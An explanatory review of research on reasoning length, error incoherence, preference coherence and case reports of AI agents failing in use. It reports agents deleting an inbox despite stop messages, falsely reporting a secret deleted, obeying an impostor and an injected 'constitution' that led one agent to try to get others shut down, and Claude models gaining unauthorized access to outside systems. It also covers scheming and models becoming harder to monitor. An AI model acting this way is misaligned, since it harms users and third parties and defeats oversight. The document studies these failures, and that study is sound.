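A *reasoning model* is a language model that writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer while attackers tried to manipulate them, without training the models against the attacks. With more reasoning, many kinds of attack succeeded less often, and in many cases the success rate approached zero, though in some settings the extra reasoning did not help.

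In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found the same benefit in smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But when attackers could see the intermediate reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. This can happen because each extra step is another chance to reveal a secret. If each step has a 0.1% chance of revealing it, 100 steps reveal it about 10% of the time and 1,000 steps about 63% of the time.

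How much the extra computation helps also depends on training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra computation helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data. In its experiments, the models that were already robust gained the most, and differences in model size did not explain the results. The Go program that gained from search after nine rounds of training fits this pattern.

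Longer reasoning can also make answers worse without an attack. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested models on five tasks designed to expose this problem and on 15 sets of safety questions about matters such as self-preservation. As reasoning got longer, accuracy fell on some of the tasks, and the models' stated attitudes got worse on some of the safety questions. Accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests. Because the five tasks were designed to expose the problem, the results are a poor guide to how common it is. Older tasks on which larger models do worse showed little decline with longer reasoning, which suggests that larger models and longer reasoning lead to different failures.

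Newer models show no simple relationship between reasoning length and accuracy either. *HyperLogic* (2026) tested seven of them on difficult logic problems in Chinese. On the hardest third, Claude Opus 5 typically used 73,400 tokens (words or parts of words) when it was right and 9,500 when it was wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol also reasoned longer when it was right on the harder problems, but on the easiest third it reasoned longer when it was wrong. These comparisons cannot establish that more reasoning produced the right answers, because a model may stop early when it has no promising approach.

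*Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how models' values bias their factual estimates, shows that comparing longer and shorter reasoning can be misleading. In most of the models it tested, longer reasoning was associated with less bias. But most also reasoned longer when their first estimate fell on the "bad" side of a threshold, and those cases ended with less bias anyway. The first estimate could therefore explain both the longer reasoning and the lower bias. In two other tasks, higher effort settings led to less bias, which is better evidence that the extra computation helped.

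Some biases may not come from too little thinking. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models from four families with similar non-reasoning models, using 30 items based on human cognitive biases. The reasoning models were slightly more biased on average, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A model's error rate does not reveal whether it makes the same mistake every time. A model that competently pursues a wrong goal should fail in a consistent way, while a model that loses its way should fail differently on different attempts. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the two kinds of error separately, using a standard formula from statistics:

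$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. A model answers 30 times, choosing A 18 times and B 12 times. If each answer is a list with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, the correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the model's average is (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0). The calculation is then:

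$$\text{bias}^2 = (1-0.6)^2 + (0-0.4)^2 = 0.32$$

$$\text{error} = \tfrac{12}{30}\times\big[(1-0)^2+(0-1)^2\big] = 0.80$$

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{0.80-0.32}{0.80} = 60\%$$

Other patterns of answers give very different results:

| Answers in 30 attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| A 18 times, B 12 times | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 60% |
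| A 27 times, B 3 times | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |
| B, C and D 10 times each | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 33% |

The model in the third row has the highest error-incoherence but the lowest error. The model in the last row answers at random among the wrong options, yet most of its error counts as bias because it never chooses A. Hägele and colleagues calculate error-incoherence for a set of questions by dividing the total variance by the total error. Their main results use a different measure of distance from the one in this example, but the two gave similar patterns.

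The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks were difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), 500 software problems from SWE-bench, and questions about attitudes relevant to safety, such as whether a model would accept being shut down. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. On GPQA and MMLU they also varied the worked examples shown before the question, so the variance includes sensitivity to those examples.

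### Long reasoning, larger budgets and repeated attempts

Hägele and colleagues found higher error-incoherence on questions that the models reasoned about for longer on average. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median for that question had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although accuracy was about the same. In the software tasks, attempts with more actions showed the same pattern.

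In those comparisons, the models determined how long they reasoned. When the researchers raised the *reasoning budget*, a setting that limits how much a model may reason, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Only this test deliberately changed the amount of computation, and its result was the opposite of what the comparison of naturally long and short attempts found. A model may reason for longer because it is unsure, in which case the length is a symptom of the problem rather than its cause.

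Averaging several attempts helped much more. If a model makes *E* independent attempts and averages the results, the error becomes

$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{E}$$

In the example with 18 correct answers, averaging four attempts cuts the error from 0.80 to 0.44 and error-incoherence from 60% to 27%. Averaging 16 cuts them to 0.35 and 9%. Averaging more attempts can't bring the error below 0.32, but choosing the most common answer would get this question right with enough attempts. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the formula with o4-mini, using 320 answers to each GPQA question and averaging up to 32 at a time.

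By the resource test, variance between attempts is therefore a resource-only problem, but repeating the task cannot remove bias. Averaging also requires separate attempts that nobody has acted on yet, so an agent that has deleted a file cannot average that action with a better one. Repetition may also fail to fix inconsistent answers to related questions, as with the forecasting model that gave the same answer almost every time a question was repeated.

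### Whether larger models fail more consistently

Arguments based on ideal agents suggest that as models become more capable, their errors will increasingly serve a consistent goal. Hägele and colleagues found mixed evidence for this. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. On easy MMLU questions, the remaining errors were more consistent in larger models. On the hardest ones, they were equally or less consistent, though this trend was noisy. Results on GPQA were similar. The larger models were also trained with more resources of several kinds, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of computing power.

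Hägele and colleagues also built an artificial case in which they knew the goal exactly. They wrote a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function, and trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million weights, to copy its steps. Each model then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger models ended closer to the lowest point, and bias fell faster than variance as model size increased. They infer that the models learned the right objective before they became reliable at pursuing it.

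This is weak evidence about wrong goals, because every training example pointed toward the right one. The variance also has a different meaning here, because the transformers always chose their most probable output, so it came from different starting points rather than repeated attempts.

*The Hot Mess of AI* acknowledges a related limit on all its results, which come from tasks whose objectives the researchers believe had no significant errors. Bias includes both the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the developers intended. A robot that learns to seek blue doors has the first kind of bias if its reward was correct, and the second if its trainer mistakenly rewarded it for reaching blue doors. Where an objective is badly specified, the researchers expect the second kind to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model follows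 the wrong objective more exactly. They therefore recommend more work on reward hacking and on specifying goals.

### The dispute over error-incoherence

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), RobertM objected that the word "incoherence" suggests much more than the researchers measured. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent, and a model with tiny errors that are almost all variance would count as highly incoherent, though that would not make it harmless. RobertM also argued that the results on size leaned against the paper's claim, since error-incoherence fell or stayed level as models grew in most of the experiments.

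Hägele and colleagues accepted part of this. They adopted the narrower term "error incoherence", and their revised summary describes its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, said the finding on longer tasks was extremely robust. He also argued that inconsistent failures are less dangerous because different copies of a model would not work toward the same bad outcome.

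They also disagreed about scheming. Sohl-Dickstein argued that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently produce an outcome nobody wants. RobertM had suggested to another commenter that a schemer could look friendly but inconsistent during the tests. RobertM is right about this limit, because if a model behaves well whenever researchers measure it, even thousands of attempts would reveal only its ordinary mistakes. The results could still be evidence about systems that openly pursue a wrong goal.

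The paper also argues that very few possible dynamical systems (systems that change step by step) optimize a fixed goal, so models will not do so without considerable effort. RobertM replied that very few of these systems write grammatical English either, yet language models do. Like the counting argument for scheming, the paper's argument depends on what training favors. Sohl-Dickstein agreed that training can produce rare properties, and said the open question is whether models become good optimizers before or after they acquire the right goal.

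More mistakes do not automatically mean that variance makes up a larger share of the error, so the finding about harder tasks is not trivial for the reason one commenter gave, that models make more mistakes on them. In the example with two answers, a model that chooses B more often has a higher error but lower error-incoherence. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* objects more convincingly that, even for a single question, a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one. The scatter in long attempts could then come from the question, whatever model answers it.

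The measure also does not distinguish between causes. *The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* notes that an agent might lose track of an earlier instruction, fail to look for information it needs, or have the wrong values. It proposes repeating the instruction just before the decision and giving the agent a way to ask for more information. If repeating the instruction fixes the behavior, the agent probably had the right values but lost track of the instruction. Failures that persist after both changes would be better evidence of wrong values. This test could be more informative than measuring total variance because it changes one limit at a time.

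A capable system can also be incoherent in a broader sense. *The Hot Mess of AI* includes a small survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked more intelligent tended to be ranked less coherent. One commenter on RobertM's post agreed that Google is less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees, but added that it is far more capable. A system with many loosely connected aims can still have a large effect on the world.

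### Preferences that fit a single ranking

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured coherence by asking 23 language models which outcome they preferred in pairs drawn from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders, because some models favor whichever option comes first.

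They then tested whether one set of values could explain the choices. Their model gives each outcome *x* an average value *μ<sub>x</sub>* and a variance *σ<sub>x</sub>*<sup>2</sup>, and predicts

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If *x* is worth 1 more than *y* on average and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. The values fit larger models better.

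Larger models also had fewer *preference cycles*, such as preferring a parrot to a cat, a cat to a dog, and a dog to a parrot. Three pairwise preferences can combine in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so random preferences would form a cycle 25% of the time. The rate was below 1% in the largest models.

This is compatible with the results on error-incoherence. Suppose a model chooses a parrot over a cat 60% of the time, a cat over a dog 60% of the time, and a parrot over a dog 70% of the time. Its choices vary from one attempt to the next, but on average they follow a single ranking. Mazeika and colleagues measured the average ranking, while Hägele and colleagues measured how much individual answers vary when there is a known target. A model could therefore improve on the first measure without improving on the second.

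Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that fitting a ranking to a fixed list is too easy a test. If a model prefers a drug that eases a disease to a new park, it should also prefer a drug that cures the disease. They took statements from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. After checks, they kept 100 sets and compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. They tested three sizes of GPT-5.4, with reasoning off and on:

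| Model | Passed with reasoning off | Passed with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning raised coherence scores at every model size, and the smallest model with reasoning beat both larger models without it. The largest model did worse than the middle one both with and without reasoning. This is some of the best evidence that limited computation makes preferences less coherent, although the researchers also changed the prompt when they turned reasoning on. Under this strict test, a single small dip fails all seven versions, so the absolute scores probably exaggerate how incoherent the models are.

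Other studies mostly support the finding that preferences are orderly. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) scored models between 0.957 and 1 on avoiding cycles, where 1 means no cycles. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) repeated the measurement with 20 models. On questions from Quora, more capable models tended to have fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. On work tasks, this trend nearly disappeared after the researchers removed models that strongly favored options in one position. Part of the apparent growth in coherence may therefore come from capable models being less influenced by the order of the options.

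Reasoning that makes a model's preferences more coherent does not always improve its alignment. Ajayi and colleagues argue that people cannot trust an agent whose choices in one situation reveal nothing about its choices in another. But Mazeika and colleagues also found models that valued themselves above some people, and a more coherent version of such a model could act on that preference more reliably.

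A model might also not act on its preferences at all. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted preference rankings to seven recent models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, and correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices set aside for testing. It still found a gap between these preferences and the models' behavior. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) adds that a model's deployment setting can change its preferences, even though the original rankings stayed stable when the questions were reworded or translated into seven languages. A ranking from thousands of short questions may therefore be a poor guide to what the same model does as an agent with a task and tools.

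## Case reports from agents in use

Reports of failures in ordinary use show which limits real agents run into, but they lack the controls of an experiment, in which researchers can change one resource and hold the rest fixed. The people who reported these incidents did not rerun them with a better-resourced agent, so any claim about whether unlimited resources would have prevented them is an inference.

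### An instruction lost from memory

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, gave an AI agent access to her email. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that gives a language model a memory, tools and messaging accounts. Yue asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". According to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, the agent deleted her entire inbox without asking.

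A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When an agent's history grows too long, OpenClaw condenses it, a step called compaction. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Yue wrote that her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction and that the agent lost her instruction as a result. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, which is weak evidence for her explanation because the two inboxes may have differed in other ways. A test too small to trigger compaction also cannot expose failures that compaction causes.

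An agent with unlimited memory would have kept the instruction, so by the resource test this part of the failure looks like a resource-only problem. But limited memory does not explain why the agent kept running commands after Yue told it to stop. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., she sent four messages, starting with a request to describe what it was doing and ending with "STOP OPENCLAW". An earlier compaction could not have removed these new messages. Perhaps they did not reach the model while it was busy, but a larger memory would not have fixed that. Yue had to run to the computer to stop the agent. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reported that she also told a commenter she had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one.

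Yue did not need an agent with unlimited memory to protect her email. OpenClaw adds certain files to the model's input on every turn, according to *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), so a rule in one of those files should survive compaction. But the agent can edit those files, so it would be safer to use an email connection that lets the agent read messages but not delete them.

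### Six agents and twenty researchers

Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and invited twenty AI researchers to use, test and try to break them. Four agents ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual computer with 20 gigabytes of storage, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run commands and rewrite their own instructions. The study's website, also called *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, 2026), lists ten vulnerabilities and six cases in which the agents behaved safely.

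Of the four failures below, three involve a shortage of some kind. The last column is reasoning, not a finding by the researchers.

| What a researcher asked | What the agent did | What ran short | Would unlimited resources have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posing as the owner in a new channel: delete your files and give me control | Complied | Memory of an earlier channel | Probably, with this impostor |
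| Delete an email that contains a secret | Reset its own email program and wrongly reported that the secret was gone | A tool for deleting email, and a check of the result | Perhaps, with more thought beforehand |
| Keep updating a file and watch for changes | Started two background programs with no stopping point | Apparently nothing | Probably not |
| Remember all our conversations, and receive a series of large attachments | Kept a growing file and did not warn the owner before the mail server failed | Storage | Yes |

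A researcher had already made the agent suspicious by asking for other people's private information. When the researcher changed their display name to the owner's, the agent saw that the account's ID number had not changed and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a private channel, where the agent could not see the earlier conversation. There the agent accepted the researcher as its owner based on name and tone, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and handed over administrative access. A memory shared across channels would probably have stopped this researcher, but not an impostor who had never raised suspicion. Checking the ID number would stop both, and the agent would only need to remember its owner's number. Shapira and colleagues recommend this check for Discord but note that other platforms may not have a stable ID.

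In the email case, the agent had no tool for deleting a single message. The researcher kept pressing for deletion and twice approved what the agent called the "nuclear" option, resetting the local email program. The reset cut the agent off from its email but left the message on the provider's server, where the owner could still see it. Shapira and colleagues compare this to the *frame problem*, the difficulty in AI of working out what an action changes and what it leaves alone. An unbounded agent that knew how email works would have deduced that the message would survive. A bounded agent might have done so too, since the deduction is short. The false report may be the more serious failure, because anyone who believed it would have stopped looking for the message.

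The background programs are harder to explain by too little thinking. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files instead of one, the agent correctly predicted wasted resources and programs that would be hard to stop. It then left the programs running and offered to build a version that could handle more files. The agent had already worked out the consequences, so more computing power would not have given it any information it needed.

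Storage is the clearest shortage in the table. The researcher sent about ten attachments of roughly 10 megabytes each before the mail server stopped working. Unlimited storage would have prevented this, but so would a limit on attachments or a warning to the owner.

Shapira and colleagues separate failures that better engineering can probably fix from those that may require a different design. Their main example of the second kind is that a language model receives its owner's instructions and everyone else's text in a single stream, and cannot reliably tell which is which. One researcher persuaded an agent to adopt a written "constitution" stored on a web page that the researcher could edit. The researcher later added special days with new rules, including one on which the agent should try to get other agents to shut down, and the agent tried. A longer memory would have let it read more text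 without helping it know whose text to obey. Shapira and colleagues warn that making agents more capable without solving such problems may make them less safe.

The agents also resisted many attacks. According to the website, the agent that fell for the impostor and the constitution refused more than 14 versions of another attack, which hid commands in coded text, images and fake system messages. Its resources were much the same throughout, so resources alone cannot explain which attacks worked.

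### A security test that went too far

An agent can also do harm when no obvious resource has run short. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported an incident from its cybersecurity testing of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data, called a flag, from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit its use for hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations.

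Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and several similar incidents partly to poor operational security. It also identifies two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both in earlier system cards, the documents where it reports tests of its models.

If that diagnosis is right, more computing power would not have removed the cause, though this too is an inference. A stronger model might have found the flag inside the simulated network and had no reason to leave it. But it could also have found more ways to get the flag from outside, and the narrow goal would not have ruled them out. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine that faked their test logs similarly pursued the result that the test measured at the expense of the test's purpose.

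Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of real companies or other outside parties during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet, so they lacked correct information about their environment. More computation can make up for some missing information, so a model that thought harder might have noticed signs that the systems were real. Describing the test correctly would have been a simpler remedy, although it would not have changed a model that was willing to do harm to complete its task.

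The overseer also had limited resources. Anthropic first looked for incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did. It used an AI agent for the search so that it could disclose any incidents quickly, but the search missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. Anthropic came across that set in August while gathering material for the evaluation group METR, and found the fourth incident in it.

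Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. An overseer with unlimited time would have read everything at the start, so missing the fourth incident at first looks like a problem caused only by limited resources. Of these cases, this one comes closest to a comparison with a better-resourced party, although Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it began the larger search. The search's result also depends on how well Claude judges the behavior of Claude models.

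### Why incidents do not add up to a failure rate

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts do not imply a failure rate of less than one in 100 million, because Anthropic deliberately included a broad range of transcripts, many from settings where a model had no internet access and so could not have caused such an incident. The 9 failures in 43 runs at AISI give a rate of about 21%, but only for one kind of test with safeguards off. OpenClaw's email agents have no known failure rate, because nobody has counted how many inboxes such agents have handled without trouble.

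Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often their agents failed. They wanted to establish that serious failures could happen, for which a single example is enough. They also left some unsuccessful attacks undocumented. Several researchers tried to impersonate an owner before one found a method that worked, so the successful attempt alone makes the agents look easier to fool than they were. (A real attacker can keep trying too, so the failed attempts are only partly reassuring.)

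The incidents that become public are not a random sample either. An empty inbox is hard to overlook, especially when its owner works on AI safety at a large company, but an agent's false report that it has deleted a secret may go unnoticed for years. Even well-known cases can take time to reach public records. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the entry on Yue's agent, is dated June 18, almost four months after the event.

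Accounts of the same event can also conflict. Goldman reported that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, while the database entry describes an attempt to delete emails. The paper *Agents of Chaos* describes two agents that replied to each other for at least nine days after a researcher told them to respond to every message, but the study's website lists the exchange as lasting about one hour. An argument about how long agents can run out of control would depend heavily on which figure is right.

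The most important missing evidence is a comparison. To find out whether a larger memory would have saved Yue's email, someone would have to test the same model with the same instruction and a copy of the same inbox, changing only how much text it could read. A second test could keep the small memory but repeat the instruction on every turn. Each test would need many runs, because one incident is not enough to measure error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that varies between attempts.

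### Limits that protect people

A shortage of resources or ability can also prevent harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger that the company's models could cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, which are roughly abilities to do harm without anyone noticing. The report also lists as a limitation that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale.

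METR's October review of this assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), judged the risk low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. This was only a best guess. The reviewers considered Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

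Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change any conclusions. Anthropic also supplied extensive private data for a second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. The risks could therefore have been low in July even though a protection against them was already weakening.

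Nobody can precisely measure how much protection remains. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have not yet agreed on how to test whether more capable AI systems would try to weaken or escape people's control. Companies publish alignment test results, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

Overseers have also benefited from a limit on how much a model can work out without writing anything down. When a model needs written steps to solve a hard problem, a person or another AI can read them and may notice a harmful plan before the model acts on it. But in December 2026, AISI found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, one of the changes discussed in its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).
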